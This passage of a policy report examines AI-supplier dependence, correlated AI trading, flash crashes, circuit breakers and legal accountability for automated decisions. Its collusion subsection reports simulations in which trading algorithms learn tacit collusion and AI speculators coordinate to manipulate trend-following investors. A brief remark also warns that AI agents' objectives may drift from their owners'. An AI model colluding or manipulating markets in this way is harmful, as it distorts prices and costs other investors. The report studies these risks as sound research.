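| 5:28 am | The system that manages servers recovers, after engineers restrict new work and restart parts of it |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off an automatic check that was removing healthy equipment |
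| 2:20 pm | Most services are back to normal |

Engineers fixed the original fault in under three hours, but most of the outage came from the problems that followed. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost its connection to many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts expired before it could finish and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, new servers came into use before their network settings had arrived, so an automatic check marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service.

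The outage fits Perrow's theory closely. Each part of the address system was sensible, and AWS had added the three copies as a safeguard. Perrow had warned that safeguards can make a system more complex and so create new kinds of accident.

The news aggregator Particle News lists British banks, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and HMRC among the organisations affected. They were not at fault, but they all relied on AWS. Such shared dependence is one reason financial regulators want to supervise the largest suppliers directly. Customers who kept live copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies. AWS's support centre also switched to another region as planned, but faulty account data then blocked customers from it until 2:40 am.

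### Dependence on a few AI suppliers

An institution that uses a leading language model usually rents it from the company that made it, and that company may rent computers from AWS or one of its few rivals. The institution can therefore lose access to the model through a technical fault, a commercial decision or a government order.

On 12 June 2026, the United States applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred Anthropic from giving access to foreign nationals, even those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the government first allowed some approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable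 5 returned the next day.

The suspension alarmed European governments, but there is little evidence that it disrupted their work. Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock* cites a Danish broadcaster's report that public authorities had already used the models, but it doesn't describe any service that stopped. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days, and IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) judged that probably no European company had yet built its whole business on either model. The order covered only Anthropic's newest models, so customers could go back to an older one.

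The effect of OpenAI's announcement in September is even less clear. The company said it would pause training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models in which they could use tools to act on other systems. Read literally, that could include customers' agents, but press reports described it as a pause in training. It is unclear whether any bank or public body lost access to anything.

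A similar interruption could do far more harm once institutions have built models into their daily work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies may use a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools and agents that send it requests automatically. An agency might not know which of its services depend on a model until those services stop working.

European researchers disagree about the remedy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe should develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could compete, and would rather secure access to American models through contracts and trade policy. However, a supplier would still have to obey its own government, even if a contract penalised it for withdrawing service. A European model would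 avoid that problem, though an agency that relied on it alone would still have a single supplier.

An agency can protect itself against outages by keeping a second supplier ready, but this works best when the two suppliers' outages are unrelated. If each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be unavailable only 0.01% of the time. If both run in the same AWS region, one outage can stop them together, leaving the agency without the backup it paid for. The second model also needs its own tests, because switching to it could keep the agency running but change its decisions about people in the same position. In the benefit example, the replacement might treat the woman's two wage payments differently.

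### When AI could make supply chains more resilient

AI could also make institutions less fragile by giving them more time to respond to problems. A manufacturer that learns of a port closure within an hour can book another route while ships still have room. Software can monitor shipping notices and weather forecasts around the clock, including in languages the company's purchasing staff don't read, and an agent could compare fifty replacement suppliers in a morning. Automation also prevents many failures, which go unreported because they never happen. AWS relies on its address software to cope with broken hardware, and a fair judgement of that software would count the outages it has prevented as well as the one it caused.

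This is a good argument, but the Beer Game experiments support only part of it. They show that agents can order at lower cost than students after a modest rise in demand, though they don't test whether agents would spot a failing supplier early or find a new one.

Early warnings, like HMRC's travel checks, produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 1% of suppliers run into serious trouble in a given month, and a system flags 80% of them along with 5% of the healthy ones. About 14% of its alarms will be right. The system is still useful if a buyer responds to an alarm by ringing the supplier, but if an agent responds by doubling the next order, the false alarms will start the kind of swing the brewery suffered.

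Rerouting also requires a supplier with spare capacity. If ten manufacturers use similar software and it directs them all to a replacement supplier that can serve only two, the other eight will still lack parts, though they will learn this sooner. Trading firms can face the same problem when their models all sell at once. A firm that has paid a second supplier to reserve capacity is much better placed, although its costs will look too high in any year without a crisis.

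Firms could keep some of this protection by cutting their stock less than better forecasts allow. The shop that halved its forecast error could cut its spare stock from 400 boxes to 300, rather than to 200. It would still save money and run out less often in ordinary weeks, and its beer would last about five days in a week-long strike.

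## Fragility in financial markets

When a large fund sells shares, their price falls at once for everyone else who owns them, whereas a supplier feels the effect of a shop's changed order days later. Trading systems can therefore disturb one another within seconds, even if each does exactly what its owner wants.

Suppose a fund promises savers that their money will swing in value by about 10% a year. Shares are swinging by 20%, so the fund keeps half its money in shares and half in cash. Then bad news makes prices fall, and the fund's software raises its estimate of the size of these swings (their volatility) to 25%. To keep its promise, the fund cuts its shares to 40% of its money. One fund can do this without noticeably affecting prices. But if hundreds of funds follow the same rule, their sales lower prices further, volatility rises to 30%, and every fund has to cut again, to 33%.

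If each 1% fall in prices leads to sales that lower prices by a further $k$%, an initial fall of $x$ grows to

$$x(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{x}{1-k}$$

A 2% fall grows to 4% when $k = 0.5$ and to 10% when $k = 0.8$. If $k$ reaches 1, the fall does not stop by itself. In practice, low prices usually attract buyers, but those buyers need money and enough time to see that shares have become cheap.

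Fixed rules are enough to start such a spiral. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that by October 1987, American funds held $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance" formulas that sold as prices fell. On 19 October the Dow Jones index lost almost a quarter of its value, according to Mint, though economists still disagree about how much of the fall the formulas caused.

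### Correlation and monoculture

In a market with many independent traders, one trader's mistaken sale tends to meet another's mistaken purchase. How far the mistakes cancel out depends on the correlation between them. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of one trader's action, such as the amount it buys or sells in a day, and $r$ the correlation between the actions of any two traders. For $N$ similar traders, the variance of the average action is

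$$s^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) r\right]$$

The first term comes from each trader's own variation and shrinks as $N$ grows. The second comes from pairs of traders moving together, and adding more traders does not reduce it. The table gives the standard deviation of the average action.

| Number of traders | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32$s$ | 0.44$s$ | 0.61$s$ |
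| 100 | 0.10$s$ | 0.33$s$ | 0.55$s$ |
| 10,000 | 0.01$s$ | 0.32$s$ | 0.55$s$ |

Increasing the number of traders from 100 to 10,000 makes their average ten times steadier if they act independently, but makes almost no difference if the correlation $r$ between them is 0.3. At that correlation, the average of 100 traders is about as steady as the average of three independent ones.

Monoculture means that many institutions rely on the same or similar models, data or suppliers, so their errors coincide, which raises $r$ in the formula. Buying from different suppliers may not lower $r$ much. Two banks with entirely different models still watch the same prices and read the same company reports, and their suppliers probably trained both models on the same past crises. When prices start to swing, both models will estimate higher risk. Kohli cites research in which two leading language models' readings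 of the mood of financial news had a correlation of 0.78. Using a more cautious estimate of how far models agree, he calculates that the opinions of millions of AI-advised clients would vary like those of about 2.0 independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of suppliers would raise that only to 3.5.

Correlations measured in calm weeks can also mislead. A volatility rule triggers few trades while volatility is low, so funds that share one may look independent for years and then all sell at once when volatility rises.

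Traders who act alike can correct a price, as when they all sell the shares of a fraudulent company. Acting alike does harm when their shared judgement is wrong, or when there are too few buyers for everyone who wants to sell at once.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares, reconstructed the crash in a report that September.

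On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, prices were already falling because of Greece's debt crisis. At 2:32, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a further fall. Mother Jones (2010) names the firm as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the firm could have sold the contracts as a single block or had a person manage the sale. Instead it used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

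Selling in proportion to volume is normally cautious, because a busy market can absorb more sales. That day, high volume did not mean the market could absorb more. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. According to passages of the report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, more than 33% of the total, yet such firms typically hold no more than 3,000 or 4,000 at a time. The fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume sells 2,700 a minute instead of 900, even if there are no new buyers.

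| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 pm | High-frequency firms begin selling the contracts they have built up |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts among themselves and others, but add only about 200 to what they hold |
| 2:45:28 pm | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and futures prices steady and then recover |
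| 3:00 pm | Most shares are back near their normal prices |

While futures recovered, a second crisis began in individual shares. Many trading firms used software that paused trading when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check the data and the firm's level of risk. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed many of the buyers. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and shares in sound companies sold for a cent.

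During the 2010 flash crash, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled those trades, but an investor whose shares had sold for 59% below the 2:40 price got nothing back. The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

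The report's emphasis on one seller is open to dispute. The futures exchange replied that the fund's orders were an ordinary hedge and made up less than 9% of trading while they were being filled. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty in a US court to placing orders he meant to cancel. Prosecutors said his fake orders contributed to the crash, but the 2010 report had not mentioned him.

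The crash predates modern AI. The fund's program followed one fixed instruction, much as Knight Capital's faulty software did two years later. The crash is good evidence that fast systems can trigger each other, but it offers little evidence of how systems that learn, or that reason in words, would behave. Researchers have had to rely on simulations to study that.

### Runs on a simulated fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published without endorsing, tested whether AI investors would run from a sound investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can take their money out early, which pays them 1 each. To raise that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so everyone who leaves hurts those who stay. If $W$ investors leave, staying pays

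$$\frac{50 - 1.25W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

where $\theta$ measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. At $\theta = 0.7$, staying pays 1.40 if nobody leaves but only 0.92 if the other 29 do. An investor should therefore stay if she expects the others to stay, and run if she expects them to run. Below 0.5 it is always better to leave, and above roughly 0.77 it is always better to stay.

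The first kind of AI investor used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that estimates what each action pays and adjusts the estimate after every attempt. The investors practised over 500,000 rounds. When the fund's return was certain, they learned sensible behaviour. The researchers then made $\theta$ the probability that the fund would pay out at all, which left the average return unchanged. After this change, all the Q-learning investors withdrew their money, even from strong funds.

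They ran because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. In this experiment, each new result made up a tenth of the updated estimate. An investor that had correctly learned that staying pays 1.40 on average would cut its estimate to 0.92 after four defaults in a row, which happen 0.8% of the time at $\theta = 0.7$. Leaving always pays 1, so the investor would then leave and seldom find out that it had been unlucky. As more investors leave, the average payoff from staying actually falls.

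The second kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each investor was a separate copy that received the payoff rules in words and formulas and decided once whether to stay or leave. The copies ignored the risk of default, which is correct if only the average matters, and never left a strong fund. But when $\theta$ was in the middle range, some left and some stayed, because they reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Their decisions became more uniform when each received a slightly different private hint about the fund's strength, as theory predicts.

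The same model could produce different decisions from the same instructions, so monoculture does not always make everyone act alike. Because the decisions differ, the fund avoids a full run, but its manager has more difficulty predicting redemptions.

The experiment uses one fund, one language model and a very simple learning method. A trading firm wouldn't let software learn from half a million real losses, and it would probably limit what the software could sell. However, firms do train trading software in simulations, and software that learned to be too cautious there could remain so in a real market.

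### Less herding than people

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, looked for herding, which they define as ignoring one's own information to follow other investors. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the study does not represent its views. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded in turn. Each participant got a private but unreliable signal about whether an asset was worth a lot or a little, saw how earlier participants had traded, and decided what to do.

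Four language models took the professionals' places. Across several versions of the experiment, the models decided in line with their private signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They traded on other people's behaviour instead of their own signal in 0% to 9% of cases, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they tended to trade against the trend.

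The models followed other traders too rarely. Other people's trades contain information, so a trader who wants the highest profit should sometimes follow them. When the researchers explained this in the prompt, the models followed other traders in some of those cases, but still tended to avoid it. They were also easily confused, and made very few rational decisions when a red signal meant that the asset was probably valuable and a green one meant that it probably wasn't.

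Less herding in this sense does not necessarily lower $r$. Each trader in the experiment had its own signal. If 100 real funds run the same model on the same news, they can all sell at once even though each relies on its own reading and copies nobody. Hansen and Lee leave this problem aside. The models they used, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are also old now.

### Collusion and manipulation

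Trading software can also coordinate in a way that profits its owners. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, simulated a market in which several Q-learning traders have better information about an asset's value than the rest of the market. If they all trade heavily on that information, the price soon reveals it and their profits disappear. They all earn more if they all hold back, but any one of them could gain by trading a little more than the others. The algorithms still learned to hold back, without communicating or being instructed to collude.

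They did so in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, an algorithm could tell from the price that a rival had traded too much, and it then traded aggressively until the rival's profits suffered. When random trading was heavy, the algorithms gave up on bold trades after a few unlucky losses. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the shared caution was profitable here and lost money in the fund experiment. Other investors were worse off because prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew.

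This kind of collusion makes a market less fair and less informative, but it does not by itself cause a crash. More recent work by Dou and Goldstein describes something closer to a crash. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate trend-followers, who buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling. For example, speculators might push a £100 share up to £105, wait for trend-followers to take it to £115, and then sell to them. When the price drops, the trend-followers sell too, which may push it well below £100.

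Bradford De Long and three co-authors described human speculators doing this in 1990. Software that plans several trades ahead might do it over a longer period. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents on an exchange where a formula sets prices. It also finds that firms that stand ready to buy and sell can withdraw suddenly once stress passes a threshold, and may return only when conditions are much better than when they left. Both results come from models of markets and are not evidence that anyone's trading agents have done this.

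### AI-managed wealth

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated ordinary savers whose AI agents manage their investments. The simulation uses 33 years of real returns on 20 large American companies. Each saver's agent forms opinions about shares, and half the agents also use a volatility rule like that of the fund at the start of this section. Nearly a third use a rule to sell half the saver's shares after a 15% loss.

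One study measured how far AI agents' own trading pushed prices down in a five-day period so bad that only 1% were worse. Their trading lowered prices by 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The agents barely affected everyday volatility, so a regulator who watched only that would not have noticed them.

Kohli then changed one feature at a time, with agents managing 5% of the market.

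| Change | Effect on the worst falls that agents cause |
|---|---|
| Ten AI suppliers of equal size instead of one dominant supplier | No measurable change |
| Advice tailored more to each client | Up 6% |
| Agents spread each trade over five days | Down 24% |
| A cap on agents' trading after heavy flows | Down 35% |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | Down 52% |
| The last three changes together | Down 63% |

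Although monoculture strongly raises $r$, adding suppliers did not make the market as a whole more stable, because the agents' opinions mostly move money from one share to another. If all the agents prefer Apple to Exxon, they distort both prices, but the money stays in shares because they sell Exxon to buy Apple. The risk rules take money out of shares altogether. These rules respond to volatility and losses, which are much the same whichever model an agent uses. The $r$ that matters for a crash is therefore the correlation between decisions to leave the market, which can be high even if every saver uses a different model.

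Having many suppliers did help when one of them failed. Prices fell by 1.05% when a false, pessimistic signal reached the dominant supplier's agents, which made up about 80% of all agents. They fell by 0.19% when the same signal reached the agents of one of ten equal suppliers.

In a simulated replay of the 2020 crash, agents with 10% of the market deepened a fall of almost 40% by 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the falls of 2008 or 2022, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before the bottom. These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its agents follow rules instead of running on language models, and it leaves out professional investors who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them.

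### Why the experiments disagree

The way these AI traders learn explains much of why some panic and others don't. Q-learning investors learn only from their own results, so a run of bad luck can permanently change their behaviour. The language models in *Ex Machina* were given the odds in the prompt and had no record of past losses. A language model with a record of its past trades might behave more like the Q-learning investors, and many real agents keep such records.

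The information available to traders also matters. The two language-model experiments gave the models clear rules and, in the Federal Reserve study, separate signals. In a real market, a model may have little information beyond recent prices and news. Kohli cites research from 2024 in which language models' forecasts of share returns followed recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did. A model can avoid copying other traders when it has better information and still chase prices when it doesn't, so this result need not contradict the finding that language models herd less.

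Prompts can also change how language-model traders affect a market. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a study of bubbles among such traders, reports that changing their prompts changed the prices at which the simulated market settled. There is therefore probably no general answer to whether language models stabilise markets. If an investment platform writes one prompt for a million customers, the wording of that prompt could raise $r$ as much as the choice of model does.

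Finally, the experiments measure three separate outcomes: whether a trader follows her own signal, whether a fund survives and whether a share index stays steady. Kohli's results show that a change can help steady the index without affecting how similar the traders' opinions are.

### What authorities said in 2026

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in Portugal that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they respond to the same triggers in similar ways, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She said this was especially likely if the agents' objectives drift from what their owners or the public want. The Bank is studying the risk of herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. Breeden also said investors now use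 AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who also runs the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers about AI. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that Bailey was worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, the high prices of AI companies' shares and investors' growing use of borrowed money. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, concentrated instead on biased models and AI-written messages to clients.

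A case from July supports Bailey's emphasis on borrowing. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) uses press reports to describe a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI-related companies and had reportedly borrowed enough to hold listed shares worth up to four times its own money. When many such shares fell by 30% or more, lenders demanded cash and the fund had to sell all its listed shares in one discounted deal. Its assets dropped from about $45 billion to $10 billion within weeks. People had chosen all the fund's investments. If AI agents had been managing it, commentators would probably have blamed them, but debt and falling prices are enough to cause a forced sale.

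The share of trading done by AI agents is hard to establish, partly because people use "AI" for any trading software. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) attributes 60% to 70% of share trading in America and other large markets to algorithms based on machine learning. That seems high for machine learning alone, because similar estimates usually cover all algorithmic trading, including programs as simple as the one that sold futures in 2010. Most of these systems are not AI agents, and few firms in the British survey expected agents to execute trades within a year.

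AI financial advice is spreading faster than AI trading agents. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group report in which 56% of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money, and 37% of AI users used it for investment research and recommendations. Counts of trading agents would miss a saver who asks a chatbot about a falling market and then sells her investments herself. But if a million savers ask the same chatbot on the same morning, their decisions may be as correlated as those of a million trading agents, although the savers would act more slowly.

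### Halts and kill switches

Breeden mentioned circuit breakers and kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. American regulators introduced circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Today, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

A trading halt works best against a fast spiral that starts with a shortage of buyers. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers enough time to return to the futures market. But it covered only futures, and the market-wide circuit breaker for shares was not triggered because the Dow had not fallen by the 10% then required. Within weeks, the SEC and the exchanges were preparing pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

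Those pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in 471 shares and funds almost 1,300 times in total. Traders couldn't get the prices of halted shares they needed to value funds, so some funds sold for much less than the shares they held were worth. China's new circuit breaker caused worse trouble in January 2016. It paused the market after a 5% fall and closed it after 7%. As prices approached a limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and on 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night, in its first week of operation.

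America's stock-market circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The market reopened in an orderly way each time, but prices kept falling for days. A halt gives people time to think, but it doesn't change the rules in their software. If volatility remains high, a fund that must cut its shares to 33% will still have to do so 15 minutes later, and so will all the other funds with the same rule.

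A kill switch would stop particular systems while everyone else kept trading. This is attractive if one supplier's model has gone wrong, because a market-wide halt would also stop unaffected traders who might have bought. But the regulator would have to know within minutes which orders came from that model, including those that reached the market through a broker or a person who followed its advice. It would also have to decide what happens to half-finished trades. If the switch stops an agent that has bought shares but not yet sold the futures meant to offset them, the agent's owner is exposed to a fall in the share price. Switching off agents that were buying could also repeat the second stage of the Flash Crash, when many firms' safeguards removed buyers at once. A switch that blocked only new sales would avoid this, but it would also prevent savers with good reasons to sell from doing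 so.

A cap on agents' trading is a milder option, but in Kohli's simulation the strictest cap, used alone, restricted trading on 54% of days. When clients also had different risk settings and agents spread their trades over five days, a looser cap restricted trading on only 0.7% of days. This suggests that a cap works better if regulators and platforms have already reduced the chance that everyone sells at once.

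Kohli found no measurable cost to savers on average, but his estimates are too uncertain to rule one out, and results differ between savers. If an investment platform varies its agents' settings, some clients' agents will sell at the first sign of trouble and others much later. If prices keep falling, the late sellers lose more, and the platform would have to explain to them why it gave other clients a more cautious setting.

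## Legal responsibility of officials, firms and suppliers

If an investment platform's AI agents sell too late and customers lose money, someone should have to explain why. The law can name a person to do this, put the duty on the institution that uses the system, or regulate the company that supplied it. Each approach creates accountability only if someone must answer questions, can change the system, and loses something if the answers are poor.

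### Named managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators could rarely tie a bank's failure to one executive, because committees had made the important decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covered banks from 2016 and most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve the person first. They can fine a manager for a firm's breach if they prove three things:

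1. The firm broke a rule.
2. The manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

Suppose a lender's supplier updates a model, which then starts refusing loans to people who received two wage payments in one month. The regulator would first have to show that the lender broke a rule, such as by failing to monitor how customers were being treated, because a wrong refusal is not in itself a breach. It would then look at what the manager in charge of lending had done. She probably should have made sure that staff tested the update, that she received figures on refusals, and that someone could restore the old version, though she did not have to foresee the specific problem with double paydays. If refusals doubled in March and she asked no questions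 until June, she would have a weak defence.

The closest precedent is a fine over a computer failure at the British bank TSB, which did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and the problems that followed took until December to fix. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him for not doing enough to check those assurances. A manager who accepts an AI company's own test results without question could be in a similar position.

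It is less clear how much checking is enough. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers who use AI. The committee also accused the regulators of taking a wait-and-see approach. The Bank of England rejected that description, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), and the Treasury replied that existing rules already covered AI.

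The FCA published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance in July. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that the review considered the regime robust where AI supports a human decision, but expected more autonomous and opaque systems to make it harder to identify who is responsible. *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, notes that respondents did not want new rules for AI, even though it remained unclear what "reasonable steps" meant.

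On 19 October the FCA published 20 short examples of good and poor AI practice, which create no new requirements. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA wants senior managers to understand the AI risks in their areas and get expert help where they need it. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems when they appeared. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that the FCA wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses.

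BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, since telling managers to take reasonable steps to understand AI mostly repeats the legal test. But the examples do make it harder for a manager to defend adding governance after launch.

Naming managers also doesn't remove the problem of many hands. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that several senior managers may be responsible for one AI tool. In the lending case, the heads of lending, technology and risk could each reasonably have thought another was checking the update.

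### Duties on banks and brokers

American bank regulators have put more of the responsibility on the institution. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to keep a list of their models, test them, and have people other than the developers review them. The regulators called this review "effective challenge" and said the reviewers needed competence, an incentive to find faults, and enough influence to get the model changed.

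In 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan, America's largest bank, approved a new model that the bank's London traders used to measure their risk, despite concerns about how it worked. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result and made the market look calmer than it was. The traders lost more than $6 billion, though the spreadsheet was only one of the causes. The OCC, a US bank regulator, ordered the bank to improve its control of models.

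On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new guidance lets banks focus on their riskiest models. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It sets no enforceable standards, as FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes.

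The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank that scores borrowers with a small regression therefore has guidance on how to test it, while a bank that uses an agent for the same job has only its general legal duty to operate safely. There is a case for waiting to issue guidance on these systems, because methods designed for models that produce numbers may not suit systems that write text and take actions. Leung's *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (2026) reports that the regulators planned to request information on AI separately.

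Rules on trading are more specific. The US market access rule, under which the SEC brought its case against Knight Capital, requires brokers, which can stop orders before they reach an exchange, to have automatic limits for doing so. The broker must control these limits directly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

A firm can still set a limit too high to be effective. Merrill Lynch, another large broker, allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a company that traded an average of only about 79,000 shares a day. In 2016, the SEC found that Merrill's weak controls had contributed to sudden price swings on at least 15 occasions.

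The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, has tried to make supervision of algorithmic trading controls more consistent. Its briefing of 26 February 2026 covers order limits, testing, governance and outsourcing, and touches on AI (ESMA, 2026). The briefing is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

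Linklaters' briefing *MiFID II* draws on lessons from a 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares and discusses hard blocks, which reject an order, and soft blocks, which warn a person who can then continue anyway. The crash began when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. For the rest, he got a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which he could see only the first 18 lines, and he dismissed it without having to scroll down. A trading program sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. The trader could override the software too easily, whereas the concern in Australia's aged-care system was that staff could not override it.

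### When a computer gives a wrong answer

A firm can be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, a Canadian whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could claim the reduction after travelling. Another page on the airline's website correctly stated that he couldn't, and Air Canada refused to pay.

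In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada provided no evidence of how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

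In *Pintarich* (2018), Australia's Federal Court ruled against a taxpayer in a dispute over a letter that a tax official had produced with software. The letter told Mr Pintarich that a lump-sum payment would settle his debt, including interest. After he paid, the tax office said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. The majority held that the letter was not a legal decision because no official had actually considered whether to cancel the interest. The dissenting judge warned that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with automation.

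Australian laws that let computers make decisions usually treat the computer's decision as an official's, so a claimant has a decision to challenge and an official who is legally answerable for it. But that official may never have seen the case and may be unable to explain the result.

### Rules for governments

The main US federal rules are in memoranda from the White House budget office. One from April 2025, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects, monitor it, train its users and provide appeals. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using any system that didn't. Each large agency must also have a chief AI officer, who can waive the requirements in particular cases.

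The arrangement provides someone who can be questioned and, in principle, the power to stop a system. The consequences of a breach are weak because enforcement depends mainly on other parts of the same government, and a claimant ordinarily can't sue over a breach of a memorandum. Brookings found that most high-impact systems in operation lacked some risk information, but it used the 2025 inventory, which predates the deadline, so the finding does not prove that agencies broke the rules.

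Australia is still designing its rules. On 20 July 2026 the government included a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies in a list of AI safety priorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Attorney-General will lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Robodebt royal commission had called for legislation three years earlier. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to create a mandatory framework. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) criticises the fact that Australia still did not have one.

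The Australian government wants to automate more decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. It introduced a bill on 14 May, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The government has talked about automating low-value, routine claims that meet clear criteria. But the bill also covers decisions that involve discretion or "evaluative" judgement, such as what support a person needs, according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

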